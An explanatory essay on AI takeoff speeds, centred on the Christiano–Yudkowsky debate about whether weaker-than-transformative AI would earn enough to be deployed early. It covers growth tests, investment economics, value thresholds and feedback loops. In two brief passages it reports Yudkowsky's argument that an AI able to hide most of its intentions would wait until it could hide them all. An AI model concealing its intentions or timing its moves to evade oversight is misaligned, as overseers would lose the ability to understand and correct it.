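# Whether AI systems weaker than transformative AI would be valuable enough to deploy early

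## The claim that weaker AI would already be valuable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means one AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Either could arrive first. Several narrower systems might together transform the economy without any of them being an AGI, and a laboratory might have an AGI before anyone outside had used it. Some researchers define "transformative" numerically. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, counts software as transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast once people used it wherever that was profitable. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* cites this definition with reservations. World output now grows about 3 percent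 a year, so ten times that would be about 30 percent.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest influence on the world to far exceeding human abilities. Researchers disagree about how long it would last and how to measure it. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them, while others look at economic growth. The blogger Scott Alexander explains why the speed matters in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a gradual takeoff, people can test systems somewhat below human level and governments have time to respond, whereas in a sudden one, anyone hoping to make AI safe has to prepare beforehand, without trial and error.

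A partial system is an AI system that does only some of the tasks in a job or an economy, or does them less well than people, and so needs people around it. If such systems are commercially worth deploying, AI will start to change the world well before AGI; otherwise, the years before AGI could look quite ordinary.

### Christiano's argument and his growth test

The best-known case for the gradual view comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that AI would transform the world through continuous acceleration, not through one breakthrough by a small group. His short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, reduces the case to two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real one. The second is that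 "a crappier AGI would have almost as big an impact." Together, these premises imply that the world will change radically before the strongest AI arrives.

He illustrated this with growth rates. He argued that before AI can make world output grow 100 percent a year, it will be able to make it grow by, say, 50 percent. He thought the gap between the two would probably last years, not months or decades.

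He also offered a test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling as well. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent. By Alexander's figure, world output currently doubles roughly every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 percent a year. The 50 percent annual growth in Christiano's illustration would double output in about 21 months, between the one-year and four-year thresholds.

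Even the slow version would be strange by historical standards. *Hyperbolic growth*, another of Christiano's posts, lists estimated doubling times of world output since the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years and the next 600. Later ones took 200, 100, 40, 40 and 20 years. The quickest took 15 years and ended in 1975, after which growth slowed. A four-year doubling would be nearly four times as fast as that.

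"Slow" is a poor word for a slow takeoff, which can still be steep. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten) compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away but the slope is too steep to ski down safely. Christiano explained that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world more, and sooner, than a fast one does. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

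### Why the argument depends on the impact premise

A sceptic can easily accept the difficulty premise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the leading advocate of the fast view, went through the essay section by section in September 2021, in a written exchange that he and Christiano then continued live. He allowed that there is nearly always some precursor. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear pile at the University of Chicago went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. But earlier nuclear experiments produced little net power for anyone to use. One can accept that precursors exist and still deny, as Yudkowsky does, that they would have had a comparable effect on the world.

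Christiano conceded that his pattern had exceptions, and called nuclear weapons the biggest. He thought the best argument for the other side was the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. On that comparison, a slightly worse AGI would be like a chimp and so not very useful. He answered that evolution never selected chimps for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI for it. Both men expect weaker systems to come first, but they disagree about how valuable those systems would be.

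In the companion post, Christiano answers several objections by appealing to a worse version of AGI. For example, AGI might be much quicker to deploy than today's AI, but he argues that a worse AGI would take an intermediate time. Similarly, AGI might improve itself, but a worse AGI would do so more slowly. These replies don't show that the intermediate systems would do anything people cared about, so his argument also depends on usefulness declining gradually as ability declines.

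As Christiano words it, the impact premise covers AI slightly weaker than AGI. Extending it to much weaker systems means applying it repeatedly, and the losses compound, so it matters how much value is lost at each step. If each step down in ability keeps 90 percent of the value, ten steps keep about 35 percent and thirty steps about 4 percent. If a single step loses 99 percent of the value, everything below it is nearly worthless, however little value the other steps lose. The steps also have to be far enough apart in time for someone to build a business on one before the next one arrives.

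Christiano's argument does not require every weak system to be useful. In the 2021 exchange he described the first demonstration of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, as almost useless. He expected a series of poor coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, that would speed up programming a great deal before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. The dispute is over whether the value of such systems would rise from near zero early and steadily enough for the world to notice before AGI.

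### Four meanings of "valuable enough to deploy"

People who agree that a system is "valuable" may still disagree a good deal, because a system can meet one standard of value and fail another. The lowest standard is that the system is worth using. For a buyer, this means that the result, after accounting for the price, the time spent checking it and the expected harm from its mistakes, is better than what the buyer would otherwise have done. A mediocre tool can therefore be worth buying for someone who would otherwise have nothing.

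A system is profitable for its developer if the money it brings in, directly or through another product, covers the cost of running it and eventually of building it. A service can be popular with users and still lose money on every request.

AI can be valuable without having much visible effect on productivity statistics. Productivity is output per hour of work, and national accounts measure output mostly through what people pay, so a free service can save its users a great deal of trouble and hardly affect the figures. The overall price level can also hide the size of a price cut that affects only part of the economy. If AI made half the goods in a $100 basket ten times cheaper and left the other half alone, the basket would cost $55. If it made the same goods ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost just over $50.

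The highest bar is transformative value, on the scale of the industrial revolution. The growth test is meant to measure this, and current world growth is far below that bar.

Translation software can be valuable to users whether or not it is profitable for its developer. Google Translate has more than a billion users a month, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Translate Turns 20 With A Billion Users, Translates Over 250 Languages* (2026), and BGR's *This Popular Google App Just Turned 20 Years Old* (2026) calls it a game changer for travel abroad. The tool is plainly worth using for tourists, because their usual alternative is gesturing, a mistranslated menu does little harm, and the waiter's reaction often reveals the mistake. But that doesn't show that it is profitable. Google's live translation through headphones, which works in more than 70 languages, is free to users, as MacRumors' *Google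 Translate iOS App Gets Real-Time Headphone Translation* (2026) notes, so any money Google makes from it must come indirectly.

*Machine Translation* (Spulak 2025), a guide for American state courts from the National Center for State Courts, advises courts never to use machine translation for court events or to convey legal information. It cites a 2021 study of Google Translate on hospital discharge instructions, which found 94 percent accuracy in Spanish, 82 percent in Chinese and 55 percent in Armenian. Even the Spanish figure worries Spulak. A defendant who receives the wrong hearing date may miss the hearing and face arrest, or lose the case by default. The software may make errors at the same rate for a tourist and a defendant, but each error does the defendant far more harm, and a person who reads only one of the two languages cannot spot it.

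That accuracy study is old for this field, and AI translation may be becoming acceptable for more uses. Murphy (2026) reported in July, in *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*, that Ireland's Courts Service, which spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, was considering AI translators. Considering them falls short of relying on them, but the potential saving is evidently large enough to interest a cautious buyer.

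Yudkowsky also imagines a company selling translation software better than any human translator for six months before AGI. He says many people would pay for it and the company would make a lot of money, but world output would not double. Language is only one of the barriers to trade, migration and hiring across borders, and the others are mostly legal. The software would therefore be profitable but far from transformative. Sales of partial systems show that they have some value, but do not establish Christiano's conclusion.

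### Tasks, complements and substitutes

The court example covers only interpreting at hearings, but courts do other language work too. Economists distinguish a task, a unit of work with its own result, from a job, the bundle of tasks one worker does. A court's language staff may interpret testimony, translate forms, answer questions at the counter and check other people's translations. Software that shouldn't be used to interpret testimony may do well at another of these tasks. Spulak accepts machine translation for brief, simple exchanges outside the courtroom and for first drafts that professional translators then review.

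The superior court in Orange County, California, used AI to draft translations. It adapted a commercial product to Spanish and Vietnamese legal vocabulary and hired certified translators and interpreters for quality control. The State Justice Institute, an American body that funds court improvements, reports better accuracy, lower costs and faster case processing.

Two tasks are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if doing more or better of one raises the value of the other. In Orange County, the machine's draft substitutes for a human draft but complements human review, because more drafts give certified reviewers more to do. A partial system that would be a dangerous substitute for the whole job can therefore be valuable for one task, provided that people still do the rest.

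Substitution also affects the result of Christiano's growth test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the possibility that AI could improve gradually and still fail the test, because its share of the economy stays small until it is about to become transformative. A reply to that post considers the case where AI perfectly substitutes for human work, so world output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output equals human output, since the total then goes from two units to four in the following year. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to half of the total and human output also grew a little, so the total slightly more than doubled. Takeoff therefore counts as slow.

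The margin is thin. If AI output instead quadruples every year while human output grows 3 percent, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about half of human output. Total output has grown by roughly two-thirds over the preceding four years, so the takeoff fails the test, even though AI is by then producing about a third of world output. Failing the growth test would therefore not by itself show that weaker AI had been of little value.

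## Why a market would be expected to sell weaker versions first

The growth test detects AI only once AI has become a large part of the economy. Christiano expects weaker systems to reach that scale because people would make money by selling them. "Valuable" here means profitable for the developer.

### From useful to sold

Developers, unlike evolution, set out to make something useful. In the passages of *Takeoff speeds* that he debated with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that if an ability would make AI much more useful, designers will accept a slower or more expensive system to have it early. The ability should therefore first appear in a poor form that people can still sell.

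A buyer would compare a weaker AI system with hiring an employee, using older software or leaving the work undone, since nobody is selling an AGI yet. Suppose a small firm spends $4,000 a month on bookkeeping, and an AI system can do half the work but costs $500 a month to check. The firm should be willing to pay up to $1,500 a month for it, and 100,000 such firms would together pay up to $1.8 billion a year. A company that could build the system for $300 million should have little trouble finding investors. If it waited until it could automate all of the bookkeeping, a competitor could take the customers in the meantime.

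When Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in November 2021, Christiano stated the general argument as two rules of thumb. If many people work on a problem and make slow, steady progress, a giant jump is surprising. And if a problem is worth a lot of money, many people usually work on it. He meant these as descriptions of what typically happens, with exceptions. Applied to AI, they imply that nobody will go straight from a worthless system to one that transforms the economy, because well-funded competitors will already have built and sold the systems in between.

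### The half-price predecessor

*Takeoff speeds* also uses an argument about financing to address the worry that AI might go from weak to very strong within a single training run. Christiano reasoned that if a developer can find $X to build a world-conquering AGI, then half a year before, another developer would almost certainly have done well to spend $X/2 on a system that could "merely radically transform the world", because its profits over those six months would have been enormous. He made a similar argument about military power, in which an earlier developer could have spent less and used the resulting advantage to take the later developer's assets.

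The expectation that developers would sell weaker systems first assumes that those systems would earn back their training costs before better ones replaced them. In a hypothetical example, the final system costs $10 billion to train and earns $100 billion a year, ignoring running costs. Six months earlier, a developer could have trained a weaker system for $5 billion and sold it until the final one replaced it. If the weaker system is 60 percent as valuable, it earns $30 billion in those six months, for a profit of $25 billion. If it is 2 percent as valuable, it earns $1 billion and the developer loses $4 billion. The developer breaks even at 10 percent.

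So Christiano's argument doesn't require the weaker system to be nearly as good as the final one. The more the final system earns relative to its cost, the smaller the fraction of its value the weaker system must have, and a system that could take over the world would presumably earn a great deal. But that fraction depends just as much on how long the developer can sell and how much of the revenue it keeps.

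| Change to the example | Most the developer could earn, if the lesser system were as good as the final one | Share of the final system's value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | 10% |
| The final system would earn $1 trillion a year | $500 billion | 1% |
| Approval and installation use up three of the six months | $25 billion | 20% |
| Competition leaves the developer a fifth of the earnings | $10 billion | 50% |
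| A rival releases the final system after one month | $8.3 billion | 60% |
| Three months lost, and a fifth of the earnings kept | $5 billion | 100% |

In the last case nobody would finance the lesser system, however useful it was.

The earlier developer has older methods as well as half the money. In a September 2021 discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that a year of software progress was worth about as much as doubling the computing power, while Yudkowsky suggested that three months might be enough. A six-month lag would then reduce effective computing power by a factor of about 1.4 on Christiano's guess and 4 on Yudkowsky's. If the budget is also halved and chip prices stay the same, the earlier developer has the equivalent of about 35 percent of the final system's computing power on Christiano's guess and about 12 percent on Yudkowsky's.

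The $X/2 argument doesn't establish how much of a system's value would remain if it were built for half the price. Yudkowsky accepted that if technology, intelligence and the surrounding economy all responded smoothly, someone should be able to get rich from a more primitive version of a world-changing system. He complained that Christiano was assuming this smoothness. Christiano's wording supports the complaint, because he already describes the half-price system as one that would radically transform the world. If it would do much less than that, nobody gives up absurd profits by not building it.

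### Big surprises in small fields

Christiano's evidence for smooth progress comes mostly from other technologies. He thinks sudden leaps happen in fields where few people are trying, and his example is the board game Go. By his estimate, Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015, and then the best program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, arrived about ten years ahead of schedule. He conceded that this was a big jump, but hardly anyone had invested in computer Go before, so a large laboratory could quickly overtake the hobbyists. He argued that such jumps become much rarer as a technology becomes important, because an innovation usually starts small and has grown into an industry by the time it has a large effect.

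In a later conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman argued from the law of large numbers that individual breakthroughs tend to average out when thousands or millions of people contribute to a technology. Cotra added that Christiano expects smooth progress only in things that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. The Wright brothers' first flight didn't change that cost, so it isn't evidence against his view.

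Yudkowsky objected that having most of the ideas behind a success usually brings in much less than most of the money. He asked for an earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also asked for a cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He couldn't think of a clear case where a precursor with nearly all of the ideas had a comparable impact.

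Christiano said he had no strong view about how much technology a precursor would share with its successor. He claimed that whatever the decisive system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing, perhaps more slowly. By that standard, the Amazon question is a poor test, because people could already buy books in shops and by post before Amazon existed. A predecessor could also have no market value now but have earned good money for a few years before Amazon drove it out of business. That would be enough for the $X/2 investor, who needs only six months of profit and can go bankrupt afterwards.

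Bitcoin is a harder case. Christiano answered that it was small even compared with the AI industry of 2021, but he gave no figures, and Yudkowsky had just pointed out that Bitcoin had grown to a trillion dollars. Yudkowsky's explanation of Bitcoin supports Christiano better. He said that improving on e-gold, an earlier digital currency, by 10 percent would have been pointless because governments had made e-gold illegal. Only something clever enough to get around regulators could succeed. On this account, the weaker version failed because of the law, and buyers might have been happy with it.

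Yudkowsky thinks regulation limits what AI can change in much of the economy. He expects it to keep somewhat better aeroplanes, medicines and houses from making much difference, however good the AI that designs them. Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines without waiting for housing or health care. He found it improbable that every country would refuse to build them. Cotra pointed to work that customers never see, such as shipping logistics and Google's use of machine learning to divide work among its own AI chips, which didn't need anyone's approval. Yudkowsky answered that dividing work among chips soon runs out of room for improvement, though he thought a much better version of Codex could matter in many more places. Regulation therefore seems to move early sales to other industries more than it prevents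 them, at least while some large industries remain open to AI.

### Whether investors will be looking in the right place

Even a crowded field can contain methods that few people work on. Yudkowsky imagined a trillion dollars going into what looked like AI research while someone built the decisive prototype using one of these neglected methods. One could defend Christiano's rule afterwards by calling the method a small field of its own, but the rule would not have helped anyone predict the event.

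Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play, was a current example of a sudden jump in capability. One estimate was that the best comparable earlier program would need four times as much play. Christiano didn't find another fourfold gain shocking, because he thought the two previous years had probably brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold. He also said that learning Atari games quickly had almost no economic relevance, and that the problem was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be. He would have been really surprised if the paper had turned out to be essential for making robots work.

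Yudkowsky replied that people might neglect the last step to AGI in the same way. Christiano agreed that his argument assumes the opposite. It requires the line of research that leads to transformative AI to be mainstream, with more people working on it than worked on language models in 2021. This assumption is probably the most vulnerable part of the market argument, because investors can only fund the precursors they recognise, and an approach with no useful products yet gives them little evidence to judge it by. Christiano's best reply is that higher stakes attract more speculative money, so even unpromising approaches get more attention.

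Yudkowsky doubts that investors are so alert. Share prices were falling that September over Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property developer he had read about several weeks earlier. He asked why companies would reliably invest in early applications of AGI if even stock markets, with their many traders and low barriers to entry, could be late. Christiano replied that the market had dropped 1.5 percent in a few days, after falling 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself. A lag of several weeks does little harm to a product that will sell for years, but it would be more serious for the $X/2 investor, who has six months in total.

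Vaccines make a better example for Yudkowsky. He wrote that if investors funded everything worthwhile, mRNA vaccine factories would have been ready when Covid-19 appeared, because fast vaccines are so valuable in a pandemic, but they weren't. However, he also mentioned that his better-run world would have no artificial limits on vaccine prices. Real investors had to expect such limits, so they may have failed to build the factories less because of poor foresight than because they expected to receive too little of the vaccines' value.

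### Who gets the money

Yudkowsky raised this problem for AI as well. Yudkowsky and Christiano recognised that if several firms sold coding assistants, the firms' income could be a bad measure of progress. Yudkowsky thought the firms might earn much less than the value they produced, and that better technology might not do much to change this. Suppose an assistant saves a programmer $100 a month and costs $10 a month to run. A single seller could charge $80. Three sellers of equally good assistants would undercut one another until the price was close to $10, and programmers would keep nearly all the benefit.

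Once the assistants exist, this competition can help spread them quickly. Each developer has already spent the money on training, so any price above $10 is better than no sale. But investors have to decide whether to fund the next system before its training starts. If they expect a price near $10, they may not fund it, because they would have no way to recover the cost of training.

Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that much better machine translation was within reach and would create enormous economic value, even if competition or free service from Google left almost no profit in it. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on it, most of them applying known techniques to new languages or making tiny improvements to publish. Christiano's middling forecast for 2024 was real-time written translation about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person could type at full speed.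 He imagined that Google would have a sizeable lead and give most translation away, and that the field's total revenue would be perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, which is very little for a tool that would let people hire and converse across languages.

Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, so a sudden jump to a very large value would surprise him and count against his view. He said he would probably be no more surprised than Yudkowsky if some AI product failed to make money. For Codex, he suggested a quick rise to under $10 million a year, then a doubling every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

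Developers also have less to gain from a product that will soon be obsolete. A company that expects a much better model next year has little time to recover its costs, and a customer who would have to retrain staff may wait for the better model. Yudkowsky gave the extreme case of a company that has the technology for a true self-driving car, but whose AI ends the world a few years before the company gets permission to sell the car. Christiano thought self-driving cars would probably be common by then, so the case depended on whether the company could add its improvements to cars already on the road.

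His answer applies to more than cars. A company that has already won approval for a mediocre product and installed it can often upgrade it much faster than a newcomer could launch a better one. This gives companies a reason to sell early versions even at a loss, since they keep the customers and permits for the next version. In the invented example, this would recover some of the three months lost to approval and installation.

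### Keeping a system that would sell

A developer may gain more from using a system than from selling it. Chips limit how many copies of a model can run at once, so serving customers can leave fewer copies for the developer's own research. If customers would pay $10 for an hour of the model's work, but that hour is worth $15 to the developer's research, the developer does better to use the hour itself. The weaker system is still valuable enough to use early, but it isn't sold, and outsiders may not know it is being used.

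In a discussion with colleagues, Christiano said people would very likely use AI mostly to improve hardware and software. AI might double the speed of AI research, then double it again after another six months, and again after three. He guessed that by the time AI took over its own improvement, research and manufacturing in hardware and software would probably make up 10 to 20 percent of GDP. Outsiders would find it hard to miss spending on that scale, even if nobody sold the AI systems.

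Yudkowsky describes a much quieter scenario, in which a laboratory tries a model on a dozen internal experiments and it helps a little with building smaller AIs. The next generation is substantially better at this, and the staff give it ten times as much computing time while they debate whether to tell anyone outside. The weaker model is of some use, but nobody sells it, and the world has no chance to react.

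Caution is another reason to hold back. Yudkowsky considers a developer whose AI can design advanced nanotechnology, but not well enough to prevent another developer from causing a catastrophe. Demonstrating it would attract unwelcome attention without making anyone safe, so he expects the developer to wait. The profits in the $X/2 argument would not tempt people who believed a sale would bring the catastrophe closer. But a developer can hold back like this only while it has a lead. If four rivals have similar systems, all four have to hold back, and one that sells while the others wait gets the whole market. Yudkowsky himself says that if the developer waits much more than six months, somebody else may build the dangerous version.

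A developer may also be unaware of some of its AI's abilities, in which case it could not sell them. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide most but not all of its intentions would have a reason to wait until it could hide them completely.

Withholding also changes how sudden progress looks from outside. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, in steps whose size depended on developers' arbitrary choices about when to release. If a laboratory improves a model every month but releases it every two years, the public sees one large jump. In a discussion with Yudkowsky about AI that speeds up AI research, he also thought a fast takeoff was very likely if people refused to use such systems, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to capability, and then one day became willing.

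## The counterclaim that value appears only at full generality

AI may have a value threshold, a level of ability below which a system is worth little and above which it is worth a great deal. If that threshold is close to AGI, weaker systems will earn little, however eager developers are to sell them, and most of AI's effect on the economy will arrive at once.

The case for thresholds comes from the written exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky called Christiano's impact premise a massively invalid step. He argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 ideas behind a later system, and so 95 percent of its design, might not have 95 percent of its ability or its effect on the world, or even 10 percent. He pointed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that overtook the hobbyists at Go. He thought it added very little to the AI technology of its day, yet it still broke the trend in playing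 strength.

Yudkowsky objects that a nearly complete design may give a system little of the final ability, and that a system with most of that ability may still have little effect. He offered his scenarios as counterexamples and said they weren't his only forecast. A single plausible scenario in which a nearly complete precursor changes nothing shows that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, but whether the conclusion is false depends on how likely such scenarios are. Yudkowsky readily allows that weak systems may make money, so "value" here mostly means transformative effect.

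Sharp jumps in technology are rare. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Chess programs gained a little over five years' worth at once in 2007. The group's 2018 assessment, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, reported that jumps of more than ten years seemed rare and that the group had confirmed about five. It found none of the arguments that AGI would be an exception convincing, but called the question open.

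That count leaves out cases where a measure first rises from zero, as income from a new kind of AI might. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as the profit people can make from a given amount of resources. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, with no narrower ones before it, but nobody was trying to make flying machines wide. The low base rate is a reason to doubt a threshold in AI unless something about AI makes one likely. The design of minds, feedback in AI research, or the demands of the world in which AI has to work might do so.

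### Chimps and humans

The best evidence for a threshold inside the system itself is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), restates the argument that human and chimp brains have the same main parts and that humans have no extra engineering module that would explain how they reached the Moon. The main visible difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Although it grew gradually, a huge gap in achievement opened up quickly by evolutionary standards.

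In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said that chimps have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design but less than 10 percent of human impact. He asked where to find a primate that drives with only ten times the human accident rate, since driving mostly takes vision and spatial skill. Chimps also haven't built a spaceship that gets a tenth of the way to the Moon.

He attributed the gap to generality. Building a nuclear power station takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal evolved to do. Human brains evolved for chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, but turned out to be general enough for these subjects too. An animal with a somewhat less general brain would fail at several of the necessary subjects, so it would build no power station at all rather than a somewhat worse one.

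Christiano's reply that evolution never selected chimps for usefulness is part of his broader argument that progress is continuous on whatever a process optimizes but can be very abrupt on everything else. He argued that features of a technology that nobody is working on change suddenly all the time. AI Impacts takes a similar view, and adds that humans may not have beaten earlier hominids by much at short-term physical and social success, which is what selection favoured. It infers that someone who set out to produce humanlike achievements could probably make an agent with a chimp-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat worse. Such an agent, unlike a chimp, would be useful enough for people to employ.

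Yudkowsky granted part of this. Neither chimps nor humans evolved to be useful, so he expected the path to look at least somewhat different when developers aim for usefulness. But natural selection works by adding a limited number of genes at a time. If so many abilities appeared in humans at once, a fairly small change to a chimp-like design must be able to produce abilities in many subjects together. This is a fact about which designs are possible, so it holds whatever selection was favouring.

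His rejoinder shows that a small change can matter enormously, but not that the design just before the change must be useless, which a value threshold requires. Christiano's argument requires that developers can first find other designs that are less general than a human and more useful than a chimp.

Some of the later debate concerned whether developers would keep making every simple but powerful change to their systems. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but the critique moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A comment on the post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, argues that what developers aim for matters more than how skilled they are. Evolution favoured whatever improved fitness immediately, which the ability to accumulate culture didn't do, although culture later let humans take over the world. Developers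 judge AI by its usefulness, and culture is useful, so even developers as clumsy as evolution should produce gradual progress.

This seems right for any change that immediately makes a product better. It applies less well to a change that helps only after several others are in place, because a company that judges each version by its sales could pass over it, much as evolution did. AI laboratories fund some research that has no immediate customer, so they are less limited to immediate gains than natural selection is, but nobody knows how much less.

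The analogy also depends on what made humans so successful. AI Impacts is unsure that the cause was better individual brains, since language and other ways of sharing discoveries may account for much of that success. In that case a weak AI has an advantage no chimp had, because it learns from human writing from the start. For this reason, *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI. It suggests that AI might instead be missing something hominids always had, such as long-term memory.

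Increasing model size alone seems unlikely to make AI suddenly valuable. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and *If Anyone Builds It* cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That 1,200-fold increase equals about five successive fourfold increases, each at least as large in proportion as the step from chimp brain to human brain. The models became much more useful, but no single step took AI from worthless to transformative. However, parameter count is only loosely comparable to brain size, and a later step could still have that effect.

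### Whether the first general systems would be any good

Christiano called an AI "universal" if, given enough time, it could keep learning on its own until it reached any level of ability. Universality might be the point at which AI becomes valuable if AIs stayed narrow until they reached it and could learn any job afterward. Christiano replied that it is a mistake to picture weak AI as a handicapped human whose handicap shrinks to nothing. His argument about useful abilities implies that universality should arrive early, in a slow or expensive form.

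Suppose a person charges $400 for a day's work, and an early universal system can do the same work in three weeks, using $380 worth of computing. Only customers who can wait would want it, and the developer could earn at most $20 a job. If computing costs fall by a quarter every year, that maximum rises to $115 after one year and about $186 after two. So even if universality arrives suddenly, its value can start near zero and grow as costs fall.

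Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that the first universal systems would be weaker than humans, but he denied that they would stay weak long enough to matter, because a project with an exciting result might then get 100 times as much computing power. The growth test would favor Christiano only if the early system spread through the economy in perhaps a year and then doubled world output over the next four, and if nobody built anything much stronger during those five years.

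He also doubted that the first universal AI would be poor at everything. Early humans couldn't write code or do precise arithmetic, but an AI could have both skills before it became universal. A new AI might reach superhuman strength at Go after a day of playing against itself. In the $400 example, such a system might be slow to learn unfamiliar work but far better than people at much other work. Its first version could therefore be worth a lot.

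But these skills can also earn money without universality. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned many games, as general in a weirdly shallow way. He thought neither was as smart or as deeply general as a chimp, yet each beat chimps at a wide variety of tasks. The chimp analogy is weakest here, because human ancestry contains nothing like a system with broad, shallow skills learned from enormous amounts of data. When asked whether such a system could have a huge impact without being universal, Yudkowsky answered "maybe", but he questioned how anything that limited would get past the regulators.

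### Chain reactions

A process that feeds on its own output can also have a threshold, as in Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear pile. Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that even simple models of feedback don't behave so gradually, since multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 produce hugely different results.

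The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in the next round of fission. Suppose a source adds S stray neutrons in every round. The pile then holds S new neutrons, plus kS descended from the previous round's, plus k²S from the round before that, and so on. If k is below 1, the total settles at S/(1−k). If k is above 1, the total keeps growing until something stops it.

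In AI research, S could be the progress people make without AI, and k the further progress AI adds for each unit already made. The table is based on the assumptions that k rises evenly from 0 to 1 over ten years and that each round is short enough for output to keep up with k.

| k | Output | Time left before k reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 × S | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 10 × S | 1 year |
| 0.99 | 100 × S | 5 weeks |
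| 0.999 | 1,000 × S | Under 4 days |

The table supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano expected a time when AI makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI research, and in the table this comes five years before the threshold. But most of the increase comes in the last few weeks. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's "before" implies five years before, when it might mean five days. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre at improving their own thinking to barely able to build AI, which he noted is a very short time in evolutionary terms. If k rose from 0.3 to 1.1 with a single new model, there would be no useful warning.

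The analogy is misleading about value. A pile just below the threshold is useless as a power station because it multiplies only a few stray neutrons, and even a thousandfold increase yields very little power. In AI research, the system would multiply the work of thousands of skilled people. Doubling what they achieve would be worth a great deal to their employers, and multiplying it by ten would be worth far more. A feedback threshold therefore gives no reason to think that AI just below it is worthless, at least to the laboratory that has it.

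Growth past the threshold need not be sudden either. When k is 1.001, a chain reaction takes about 693 rounds to double, which is just over a minute if each round lasts a tenth of a second and about 58 years if each lasts a month. The speed depends on how long a round of AI research takes and how far k rises above 1, and the existence of a threshold determines neither.

Christiano's best argument on feedback concerns the speed of self-improvement. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only when it could double its ability in ten seconds. At some earlier stage, doubling would presumably have taken a year, which is roughly the pace of people, and AI would have overtaken them then. He thought that if the decisive system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have done it first. Yudkowsky objected to comparing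 AI's speed with that of humans. He said he could hardly translate "roughly as fast as the humans" into his own terms, and asked when exactly hominid intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Christiano's argument assumes that AI passes through the intermediate speeds and that someone is running it when it does. A large enough jump in k would skip those speeds.

AI Impacts notes that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate the world. It would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop predicted very fast growth. One rough model, in *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement*, is an S-shaped curve. AIs are at first too weak to help much, then each unit of intelligence put into research returns more than one, and finally improvements become hard to find. The post divides this curve into a series of overlapping curves,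 one for each category of research work, with weak AIs able to help in the early categories. If there are many categories at different levels of difficulty, AI's contribution should grow in stages. Similarly, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* says that AI tools are already abruptly changing engineering and research jobs, but that self-improvement doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

### Requirements that AI must meet in full

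Ability can also improve smoothly and still be worth nothing until it meets some outside requirement. In an example from AI Impacts, boats may improve steadily, but a given boat either reaches the next island or doesn't. Yudkowsky saw such a threshold between two DeepMind programs that predict protein structures. He said AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a structure, and the original AlphaFold wasn't. Another of his examples is an AI that waits until it can hide its intentions completely.

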